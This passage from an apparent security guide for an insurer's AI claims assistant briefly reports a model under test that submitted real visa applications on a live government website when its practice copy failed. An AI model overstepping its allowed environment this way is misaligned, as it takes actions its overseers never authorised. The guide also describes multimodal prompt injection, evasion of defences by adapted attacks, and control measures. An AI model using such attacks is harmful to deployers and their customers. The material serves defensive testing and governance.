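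Phone agents have similar weaknesses. *MIRAGE* (2026) covers five agents and ten mobile apps, with the hostile content in posts and other user-written material. Every agent was vulnerable. How realistic a post looked did not predict whether the attack would work, so a filter that looks for odd or badly made images can't reliably separate attacks from ordinary posts. Each test covered only one screenshot and one action, so the results don't show whether an agent would correct its mistake at the next step or make it worse.

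### Changes that people do not notice

Published success rates for attacks that make nearly invisible changes to images are often between 60 and 80 percent. Liu and Lao argue that these figures mix cases where the altered image changes the model's answer in some way with cases where the answer contains what the attacker wanted.

One study measured separately how often altered images changed a model's answer and how often they produced the content an attacker wanted. It tested four small open models on seven pictures, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers to the clean and altered versions. The answers differed noticeably in 66.4 percent of pairs. Content related to the attacker's chosen phrase appeared in only 0.756 percent, and the phrase itself appeared in two pairs.

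This method is very unreliable for an attacker who wants the assistant to write a particular sentence, but the 66.4 percent also matters to the insurer. In one case, a model mistook an altered shipping bill for a payment receipt and listed bank details that weren't there. If the assistant misread a repair invoice in the same way, the insurer could make a wrong payment, even if no attacker could have predicted the amount. The scanned bill, the kind of document claimants send, also had the highest rate of attacker-related content among the seven pictures, at 1.38 percent.

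Transferring the attack to stronger models appears harder, but the evidence is a single trial. Liu and Lao uploaded their most successful image to GPT-4o, which detected the distortion and interpreted the picture correctly.

### What the defences achieve and cost

**Normalising inputs** means converting every file to a standard form before the model receives it. The system can re-save photographs at one size and recordings at one quality, which may destroy changes that depend on exact pixel values. Liu and Lao tested four models, and one of them, BLIP-2, gave the same answer to the clean and the altered picture in all 2,205 of its pairs. They suggest that one possible reason is that BLIP-2 shrinks each picture and then compresses it heavily, but they didn't test this explanation.

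Shrinking a photograph also removes real detail, such as a hairline crack in a wall, and can make hidden instructions appear. The insurer should therefore normalise the photograph first and run every other check on the result rather than on the original, because the result is what the assistant will read.

**Showing the user what the model receives** follows the same logic. The insurer can display the shrunken photograph, or the transcript of a voice message, and ask the customer to confirm it. This helps an honest customer who forwards a tampered invoice from a repairer. A fraudster will confirm anything, so the claims handler needs to see the same version. A preview also fails if the text is too faint to notice, as researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated with screenshots in 2025. Previews add a step for every customer, and none of the studies described here measures that burden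 or the benefit.

**Extracting and screening embedded text** means reading the words in a photograph or transcribing a recording, then checking the result with an ordinary text filter. This works best on undisguised attacks. In tests by Feng and colleagues, a speech filter called VoiceShield cut the success rate of plainly spoken jailbreaks from 17.6 to 0.4 percent. When the attacks used varied voices, the rate fell only from 45.8 to 44.1 percent.

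The extracted text should go only to the filter. If the system also pastes it into the assistant's input, any instruction in the image becomes a text instruction, which most models are more likely to obey.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues propose turning untrusted text into images before the model reads it, as a defence. The insurer could do this with the policy documents that brokers edit. It would reduce accuracy on conversations only slightly, since success on simulated customer-service tasks fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. Performance fell more on work that depends on exact characters, with two of three models solving 9 or 10 percentage points fewer programming tasks. For the insurer, a comparable error would be misreading a policy number. The method at most doubled the cost of running the models, and it doesn't protect against attacks in photographs, which are already images.

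**Checking modalities against each other** means looking for disagreement between them. If an insurance customer reports a broken window but the photograph shows a wet ceiling, a person should review the claim. A careful fraudster will make the message and the photograph agree, so the insurer should also compare them with something the claimant doesn't control, such as weather records or photographs from an earlier claim.

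The closest measured example is DeAction, which checks each action a screen-reading agent proposes against the user's task. It reduced successful attacks only modestly and raised alarms in 43 of 60 ordinary runs on the agent that also received the page's buttons and fields, compared with 5 on the agent that saw only screenshots.

The table compares some of the measured defences. The screen figures are for the agent with the list of buttons and fields. The speech figures are averages over six conditions: harmful requests read aloud unchanged, and five kinds of attack.

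| Defence | Attack success without it | With it | With it, after attackers adapted | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which examines screenshots | 89.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% | No false alarms in 60 runs |
| DeAction | 89.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% | False alarms in 43 of 60 runs |
| WARD, a detector retrained on the attack pages | 89.3% | 0% | Not tested | False alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups |
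| VoiceShield | 24.5% | 16.5% | Not tested | Refusals of harmless requests rise from 17.1% to 30.7% |
| A system prompt that warns about attacks on speech models | 24.5% | 6.4% | Not tested | Refusals of harmless requests rise from 17.1% to 46.1% |

SnapGuard did well against fixed attacks partly by chance. It checks for suspicious phrases and unusually simple images, and nearly all its alarms came from the image check because the test pages happened to have plain borders. The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

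If the insurer received 10,000 harmless voice messages a year, VoiceShield would cause about 1,360 extra refusals. Claims handlers would need about 227 hours to deal with those customers, at ten minutes each.

**Treating all media as untrusted** depends least on recognising an attack. The insurer assumes that any photograph or recording could take over the model that reads it, so it limits what that model can do. OWASP similarly recommends designing systems on the assumption that attackers using prompt injection of any kind will eventually get past the model's defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

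The insurer can adapt the two-field form it considered for policy documents to handle photographs. A model without tools looks at the picture and records the type of damage and the estimated repair cost. The part that approves payments receives only those two entries, checks them against the policy and applies the $500 limit. A note on the windowsill can then at worst produce a false entry on the form. A doctored photograph can do the same, so the fraud team still has to examine a sample. As with the policy documents, unusual cases will need a person.

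### A test matrix for the claims assistant

The insurer can plan its tests by making a matrix of input types and attack classes and writing the worst likely consequence in each cell. The matrix below includes the leak detector, which the insurer is only considering. "Tested" marks the cells a thorough text-only test would cover, and "empty" marks the ones it would miss.

| Class of attack | Typed message | Photograph or scan | Voice message | Leak detector |
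|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable instructions | Pays an excluded claim (tested) | Pays an excluded claim (empty) | Pays an excluded claim (empty) | – |
| Changes people do not notice | Filter misses a hostile message (tested) | Misreads an invoice (empty) | Answers a request it should refuse (empty) | – |
| Changes from preprocessing | – | Obeys text that the handler can't see (empty) | Hears words that the handler can't (empty) | – |
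| Harmless apart, harmful together | – | With a message: reveals a neighbour's claim (empty) | With a photograph: pays an excluded claim (empty) | – |
| False signals to sensors | – | Accepts a photograph of a screen as real damage (empty) | Accepts a recording as the policyholder (empty) | Pays for a leak that never happened (empty) |

A text-only test fills 2 of the 13 applicable cells. The product manager could accurately report that the assistant had withstood hundreds of attacks, although nobody had tested it with a photograph.

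Of the empty cells, readable instructions in photographs should be tested first because they need no technical skill and could lead directly to a payment. The testers can put each instruction from the text tests in a photograph and a voice message and keep everything else the same, so that any difference in the results comes from the modality. Tests of nearly invisible changes can wait, since these attacks take more skill and seldom produce the result the attacker wants.

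Running 30 cases in each of the ten empty photograph and voice cells would make 300 tests, which would take about 50 hours at ten minutes each. Even if all 30 attacks in a cell fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 10 percent, so the team should spend any remaining time on the cells where a successful attack would do the most harm.

The test set also needs several hundred ordinary photographs and recordings. Many should contain harmless instructions, because these are common in homes. Examples include a boiler label with instructions to call an engineer and a repairer's invoice with a 30-day payment deadline. A filter that treats these as attacks will send a large share of the insurer's honest claims to its claims handlers.

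### Video and sensors

The six studies above tested still pictures, screenshots and speech, but not video or readings from physical sensors, so their success rates are a poor guide to either. Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* lists manipulated video and signals embedded in sensor data among possible threats, but describes the company's research on multimodal threats as ongoing.

Many systems pass only some of a video's frames to the model, such as one per second, so the model's input may differ from what a person sees when watching the whole clip. Testers should save and check the exact frames the model received. They should also test the audio, both separately and in combination with the frames.

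A sensor's file can pass a check even when the reading is false. A signature can prove that the leak detector sent the reading, but not that a pipe burst. The insurer would have to test the device physically, with the sponge, and compare its readings with a second source such as the water meter. The laser pointers and light bulbs that MITRE ATLAS lists as ways to interfere with a camera also require physical tests, because editing an image file cannot fully reproduce their effects.

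Until the insurer has run such tests, it can accept videos and detector readings as evidence for a claims handler, but it shouldn't let either trigger an automatic payment.

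## Limiting, monitoring and restoring a deployed system

The insurer's testers can attack the claims assistant for weeks without trying the attack that a fraudster will use next year. After release, the insurer therefore needs to limit the damage a successful attack can do, notice the attack quickly and recover from it.

### What NIST's proof shows

NIST has given a mathematical reason for working this way. Apostol Vassilev, first author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, published a proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST's announcement on 9 June summarised the proof as showing that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

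Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a later version of that theorem by Gregory Chaitin. The argument starts with two things: a policy that forbids certain prompts, and a program, called a checker, that accepts a statement only if it is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. Vassilev first assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. The policy then forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt makes another forbidden prompt.

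The proof concerns this statement about a forbidden prompt *x*:

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

Only a finite number of programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a program searches through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts T. Writing down *n* takes few bits (20 if *n* is a million), and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough *n* the program is much shorter than *n* bits. If it ever output a prompt, T would be false for that prompt. So the checker can never accept T, even though T is often true.

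Real systems limit the length of prompts. Vassilev gives a version of the theorem for these systems, and notes that the limits are too large for anyone to test every prompt that fits. This version also covers the trivial case in which T is false for every forbidden prompt and the checker is right not to accept it.

Vassilev's proof does not establish the conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy. T concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that length. The conclusion is also false if taken literally, because a guardrail that blocks everything lets no attack through. It is plausible only for guardrails that must also let ordinary requests pass.

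In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite text. They prove that a guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text is forbidden. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would do something harmful when run is not. Under an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that misses no forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones. If outputs have a maximum length, perfect enforcement is possible in principle, although the list of forbidden texts could be far too long to store.

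### What follows for a particular system

Neither proof gives a failure rate. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts and never receive any of them, so Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum for the average error. Vassilev's proof also doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works. Nobody can use either proof to predict that the insurer's assistant will pay a false claim, or to show that one company's model is weaker than another's. Suppliers also can't use the proofs to excuse a filter that fails against a well-known attack.

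In the practical model NIST draws from the proof, red teams keep searching for new hostile prompts, developers keep updating the guardrails to block them, and the organisation prepares to limit damage and recover quickly. The goal is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have. The tests in which adapted attacks broke 12 published defences are better evidence for this model than the proof, because they measured how real defences failed.

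The insurer can also make attacks unprofitable by reducing what attackers can earn. A fraudster who needs a week to find a wording that yields a single $500 payment would earn more from ordinary work.

Amer and colleagues give another reason to limit a system's actions. If a monitor checks every action before it happens and can block it, it can enforce some rules perfectly, such as "Never pay more than $500 automatically", which only requires comparing two numbers. "Never mislead a customer" requires a judgement about meaning, so the insurer should expect some errors and measure how often they occur.

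### Controls around the assistant

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It covers agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker's involvement and excludes actions caused by prompt injection. Many of the controls also help against prompt injection. For example, a payment limit works the same way whatever led the agent to request the payment.

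The agencies' list begins with least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The claims assistant has to read the policy and claims of the customer it is talking to. When a customer logs in, the insurer's database can issue a temporary key that opens only that customer's records. A neighbour who logs in to their own account and tricks the assistant can't get the customer's file, because the assistant can't open it with the neighbour's key.

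An agent also needs its own identity. In its slides, NIST (2026) lists "access creep", the gradual build-up of permissions, among the risks of agents, and warns that when agents use people's credentials, an organisation can no longer prove who did what. If the assistant uses a claims handler's login, for example, the records will show that she approved payments the assistant approved. At a NIST workshop, Amazon Web Services (2026) said that AI systems create accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories incident responders use, so after a break-in nobody knows what the intruder could reach or which access to revoke. The insurer should list every key the assistant holds, with an owner and an expiry date for each.

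Isolation limits which other systems an agent can reach. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. An allowlist containing only the practice site would have prevented this by blocking every other network address. The agencies recommend a strict allowlist where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The claims assistant needs three addresses on its allowlist: the policy database, the payment service and the repair-price tool.

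A person should approve any action with serious consequences, and must be able to refuse it. A claims handler who gets 300 requests in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, and will soon approve nearly all of them. Amer and colleagues argue that responsible oversight requires giving the people in charge information, time and authority, as well as an approval step. The handler should see the original photographs as well as the assistant's summary, and should be able to reject a claim without explaining the delay to a manager.

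The payment service and the gateway should keep their own logs, because if the assistant writes "damage verified" in files where it verified nothing, any log it writes will contain the same error.

### The Agent Control Standard

Each maker of agent software adds such controls in its own way, so a company that switches to another maker's software may have to rebuild them. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to make them portable. According to Fogel (2026), whose company Pillar helped found the project, version 0.1.0 appeared on 27 May 2026. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation. ACS is open source, and no single company owns it.

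The standard relies on hooks, which are points where an agent's software pauses so that another program can inspect what it is about to do. As OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* explains, the standard defines how agent software exposes these hooks and how a company can enforce its policies through them. NHIMG, which writes about identities for software and machines, describes three layers:

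- Instrument places hooks at events such as the start of a session, a tool call, a memory read or write, and the creation of a sub-agent.
- Trace records these events in standard formats, so that a company's existing security monitoring can use them.
- Inspect maintains a live bill of materials, which changes when the agent gets a new model, tool or source of knowledge.

Suppose the assistant asks to pay $450 for a window. The hook at the tool call passes the request to the insurer's policy program, which checks the amount, the policy number and the day's total. The payment goes ahead only if the program approves it. The insurer can keep the same rules if it later moves the assistant to other software that supports the standard.

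The standard doesn't include those rules, and a hook can't stop an action that bypasses it. For example, if an engineer leaves a working payment key on the assistant's machine, the assistant may be able to pay without going through the hook. The insurer should therefore enforce its limits in the payment service as well. OWASP's announcement gives no measurements of how well the standard works against attacks, so for now the standard's main attraction is convenience. Buyers should check which "ACS" a supplier means, because Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification has the same abbreviation and a similar purpose.

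### How a payment cap limits the loss

The insurer put the cost of its most expensive threat, a wording that makes the assistant approve claims, at $200,000, from 500 payments of $400. The insurer can add two rules to the existing $500 limit: one automatic payment per policy each month, and no more than $10,000 in automatic payments each day. The payment service enforces all three, and the assistant has no way to change them. The most the insurer can lose through automatic payments is then

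daily cap × number of days before someone stops the payments

If the attack runs on three days, the loss is at most $30,000. The insurer expected one such attack every two years, so its expected yearly loss falls from $100,000 to no more than $15,000. This limit holds even if the wording works every time and thousands of people know it. The monthly rule also stops a claimant from splitting a $5,000 claim into ten payments.

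The cap will sometimes delay honest customers. On an ordinary day, the assistant might make 20 automatic payments averaging $300, or $6,000 altogether. After a storm, it might receive 60 such claims. The cap would allow 33, and the other 27 customers would have to wait for a claims handler. A manager could raise the cap for the day, but a sensible fraudster would also choose that day to submit fraudulent claims.

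A payment cap doesn't limit the harm from leaked files or bad advice. The temporary database keys limit leaks, but if the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a policy covers floods, the resulting dispute could cost far more than $500.

### Why most alarms are false

The cap gives the insurer time, though the total loss still depends on how quickly someone notices the attack. Automatic detectors help, but they can create an enormous amount of work when attacks are rare.

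A service might receive one million requests a day, 100 of them attacks. If its detector catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests, it would produce 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 corresponds to an attack. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 841 hours a day, or the work of about 105 people on eight-hour shifts.

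A detector that caught every attack would add only five true alerts. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference.

| Harmless requests flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Filtering in stages can reduce false alarms. A quick filter checks every request, and a slower model reads the whole conversation around each request the filter flags. Suppose the slower model catches 90 percent of the flagged attacks and clears 95 percent of the flagged harmless requests. Reviewers then have about 86 attacks and 500 harmless requests to check, which takes 49 hours. The service needs about six reviewers instead of 105, but it misses about 14 attacks a day instead of five.

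The service has to test the slow model on requests that the quick filter has already flagged. Both may flag a novelist's question about burglary, so a model that clears 95 percent of ordinary requests may clear a much smaller share of requests like this one.

If 99 percent of alerts are harmless, a reviewer who marks every alert as harmless will be right 99 percent of the time but miss every attack. To detect this, the service can mix known attacks into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. It can also group alerts with the same wording into one case and have reviewers start with cases where the system is about to spend money or release data.

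The insurer has so few conversations that a claims handler can easily review every alert.

The insurer can spot some warning signs without recognising an attack, by watching the number of automatic payments, the share of claims the assistant approves, and how many claimants describe their damage in the same words. There is no settled method for this kind of monitoring. NIST (2026) summarised three workshops and a literature review on monitoring deployed AI systems, and reported repeated calls for more guidance.

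### Responding to an incident

Suppose the assistant pays 25 claimants $400 each and reaches the daily cap by noon. The fraud team finds that all 25 described their broken windows in nearly identical words. The claimants are real customers using their own accounts, so the usual remedies for a break-in don't apply. The security blog RockCyber describes such a case as having "no login to disable and no host to reimage".

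The familiar stages of incident response still work for AI systems. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework (2026) retains preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident work. But ISACA, a professional association, found that 71 percent of organisations had never run an AI incident response exercise (Mascellino, 2026).

The first step is to revoke the assistant's payment key. Telling the assistant to stop paying is not enough, because the incident showed that claimants can talk it out of its instructions. The assistant can keep answering questions while claims handlers approve the payments. If an agent can start other programs, the responders also have to find and stop those programs. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to map in advance the ways an agent could keep running or copy a model's weights.

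Before anyone restarts or changes the system, the team should save the evidence:

- the complete input for each claim, including retrieved documents and the photograph as the model received it
- the assistant's replies, its tool calls and the payment records
- the versions of the model, system prompt, chat template, filters and tools
- the settings that control randomness in the model's answers
- the accounts involved and the time of each step

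Because the model's answers vary, the team has to replay each suspicious claim several times. A wording that works 30 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of failing five replays in a row and a 3 percent chance of failing ten.

The right repair depends on the cause.

| Cause | What to restore or change | Is retraining necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A wording that persuades the model | Tighten the payment rules, and add the wording to the filter and the tests | Not immediately |
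| An altered policy document | The last approved version of the document | No |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | The data and model from before the tampering | Yes, without the bad examples |
| A malicious package or model file | A clean machine with verified files and new keys | Only if the insurer can't verify its own model |
| A reward for the wrong behaviour | An earlier model that didn't learn from that reward | Yes, with a better reward |

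Rolling back means returning to an earlier version that worked. The insurer should restore the model, system prompt, search index and tool settings together, because an old model may use a new tool incorrectly. If the assistant keeps notes between conversations, the team also has to check them, since a hostile instruction stored there would remain after the model is replaced. The earlier version may have flaws that the insurer has since fixed, so the insurer needs to test it before putting it back into service.

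NIST, NSA and CISA recommend verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The insurer can resubmit the fraudsters' wording, attempt a payment above each limit, and then restart automatic payments with a daily cap of $2,000 for the first week.

The insurer should tell the payment provider, any customers whose money or data the incident affected, and any supplier whose product contributed to it. Slides from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish formal reports to a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety information. Warning other insurers about the wording is part of that exchange, and can start before the lawyers have worked out which formal reports the law requires.

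### What NIST's workshop found

More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups discussed these problems at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, and NIST published the results in November as Internal Report 8621. *NIST揭AI資安應變缺口 監控與鑑識面臨挑戰* (2026), a news report by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, summarises the results: the main gaps are in monitoring, collecting evidence, managing access and coordinating the response. Ordinary security tools have trouble detecting prompt injections or changes in a model's behaviour while it is running. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services. Incidents are also hard to reproduce, because an AI system can give different results under similar conditions.

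The participants called for "inference-layer telemetry", or records of what happens while a model processes a request. A network log might show only that the assistant contacted the payment service, whereas these records could also show which document the assistant had just read. The participants also wanted better management of agents' identities, common formats for incident reports, and containment plans that reflect each agent's permissions. According to 商傳媒, they also discussed rehearsals of agent failures and a shared vocabulary for classifying incidents.

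These findings are the views of experienced people, and nobody at the workshop measured whether the proposed measures shorten incidents or reduce losses. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the guide's history from 2004 to a third revision in 2025. The insurer doesn't need to wait for the next revision to start saving complete inputs and listing its keys.

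### Recovering from ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment. Many gangs also steal the files and threaten to publish them. NIST has a general profile for managing this risk, and RAID-AI, a free tool released in October 2026, addresses ransomware risk to AI systems. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* that Behnaz Karimi developed the tool with help from Yuvaraj Govindarajulu. Both are leaders of OWASP's work on AI bills of materials.

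RAID-AI is a tool for security teams to rate their own controls from zero to five. The general controls include recovery, staff training and protecting sensitive data, and the AI-specific controls cover data, tools and runtime. It links the controls to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and to goals set by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Users can also map attacks with ATT&CK, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy.

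The team's main extra task is to consider AI components that an ordinary backup plan might omit. If ransomware locked the insurer's files, it could download the base model again, but not the model it had fine-tuned on past claims. It would need a backup of that model, or of the training data and code needed to rebuild it. It would also need backups of its system prompt, search index, filters and tool settings. The backups should be stored where the assistant and its usual administrators can't alter them, and they need strong protection because they give thieves another copy to steal. Poireault cites hackers who claimed in June 2026 to have stolen AI models from the drug company Novo Nordisk.

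RAID-AI doesn't connect to a company's systems or verify the company's answers, so the accuracy of its scores depends on the team's judgement. The insurer should rate its recovery highly only after it has rebuilt the assistant from backups on a clean machine, timed the work and run its usual tests on the result. Karimi hopes to develop a similar tool for agents.

### Retiring the system

After a few years, the insurer replaces the assistant. Switching off the old one leaves its keys, files and logs in place, and nobody is likely to be watching them any more.

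The insurer should revoke the keys first, because a stolen key to the payment service can keep working long after the program that used it is gone. The inventory of keys shows which accounts, tokens and supplier connections to close. Someone should then try each old key to confirm that it fails. If the replacement system uses any of the same keys, it needs new ones before the shutdown.

Deleting the fine-tuned weights matters as much as deleting the claims used to train them, because an old copy of the weights could reveal a customer's telephone number after the insurer has erased the original record. The team should look for copies on test machines, engineers' laptops and suppliers' systems, and in backups. It also has to delete the search index, the stored photographs and the voice messages. The base model is public, so the insurer gains little by deleting it.

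Removing one system's files from a large backup is often impractical. If the insurer encrypts the assistant's backups with a separate key from the start, it can later make them unreadable by destroying every copy of that key. Setting up this separate encryption is much harder at the end of a system's life.

The insurer has to keep some records temporarily because of open claims, disputes or fraud investigations. It can move them to separate storage with few authorised readers, a named owner and a deletion date. It should also keep the bill of materials and the hashes of the deleted files. If a suspected copy of the old model appears on a public website years later, the insurer can compare hashes to check whether it is the same file.

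## Meeting legal requirements and outside audit

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on the security of AI systems. It applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Older guides to the Act may give outdated dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin six days later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" partly to late technical standards.

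| Duty or promise | Who has to meet it | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Yes | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15, for stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers | Yes | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, Article 15, for high-risk AI in regulated products | Providers | Yes | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
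| European standard EN 304 223 | Anyone who adopts it | No | Published in December 2025 |
| White House accord | Six US companies | No | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases or uses it under its own name. Large companies that break either article can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

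According to National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The list adopted in 2024 also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling claims for broken windows. Article 15 therefore probably wouldn't bind the insurer's claims assistant, even if the insurer sold policies in the EU. An insurer selling there would still have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires appropriate security for customers' personal data, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has governed insurers' computer systems since January 2025.

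### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. It covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs.

The paragraph on accidents requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup. Models can fail without an attacker. Nolte et al. explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a model may do well on data like its training data but badly when conditions change. For example, a model trained on photographs of burglaries might misjudge hail damage.

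The paragraph on attacks requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection isn't listed, but it fits the description of adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake. It is less clear whether "unauthorised" covers a customer who persuades an assistant to pay a false claim, because the customer has permission to use the assistant but not to change its decisions.

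Article 15 doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the system. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they don't have to publish how often attacks succeed. The Commission must also encourage better ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but this duty doesn't explicitly cover cybersecurity. A buyer could receive a precise accuracy figure and almost nothing about security. Nolte et al. also find shortcomings in the article and hope their analysis will help the people writing standards and benchmarks for it.

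The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system fulfils them, the law also treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's formal declaration covers the Article 15 requirements.

Providers must also monitor a system after releasing it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that they still need a monitoring plan, but the Commission will now issue guidance and a template instead of a compulsory form. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

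Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments clarify who gets this grace period. The exemption encourages companies to release early and then leave the design alone, which is bad for security.

### Duties for the largest models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their failure or misuse could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations has this risk. Providers must test these models, including with hostile inputs, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and adequately protect the model and the machines that hold it. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not list attacks that providers must defend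 against.

Few models reach this threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token. The insurer's base model, Heron-8B, has 8 billion weights, so its developer would have had to train it on about 208 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models too, but the insurer should assume that Article 55 doesn't cover its supplier, and do its own checks.

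### Standards that make the duties checkable

Legal duties that rely on words like "appropriate" are hard to audit, so standards break them down into requirements that somebody can check. In the EU, a company that follows a *harmonised* standard (one that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal) is legally presumed to have met the duty that the standard covers.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18282, a standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, for this purpose. ISO/IEC 27090, an international document on security threats to AI systems, was also still a draft in 2025. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so a certificate of compliance with it wouldn't mean much. Anyone planning to rely on either document should check its current status.

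A third European body, ETSI, already adopted its standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) sets out 13 principles across design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation, so following the standard probably doesn't bring the legal presumption, though it is useful preparation for Article 15.

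The ETSI standard grew out of a voluntary British code. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* traces its first version to a UK public consultation on a code of practice, which the government published in January 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* also lists guidelines on secure AI development from the British and US cybersecurity agencies as a source. One definition in the European standard still refers to "the voluntary Code". The first version appeared in April 2025 and divided the 13 principles into 72 items that a company can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

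In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI also distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model, from system operators, who run it. The insurer is both, because it fine-tuned Heron-8B and runs the fine-tuned model.

| Provision | Force | What it would mean for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented model, assess its risks and add controls | Shall | Explain the choice of Heron-8B, whose developer doesn't disclose its training data, and give customers this explanation |
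| Manage the risk of functions the system doesn't need, such as extra modalities | Shall | Switch off video input if claimants have no use for it |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Should | Hire outside testers, or have a good reason for relying on its own staff |

The first two are easy to check. A broader provision requires developers and operators to ensure their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No system withstands all of them, and ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that AI systems will remain at higher risk even after a company applies controls, so an auditor has to decide how much resistance is enough.

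### The US commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on the most advanced AI models. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

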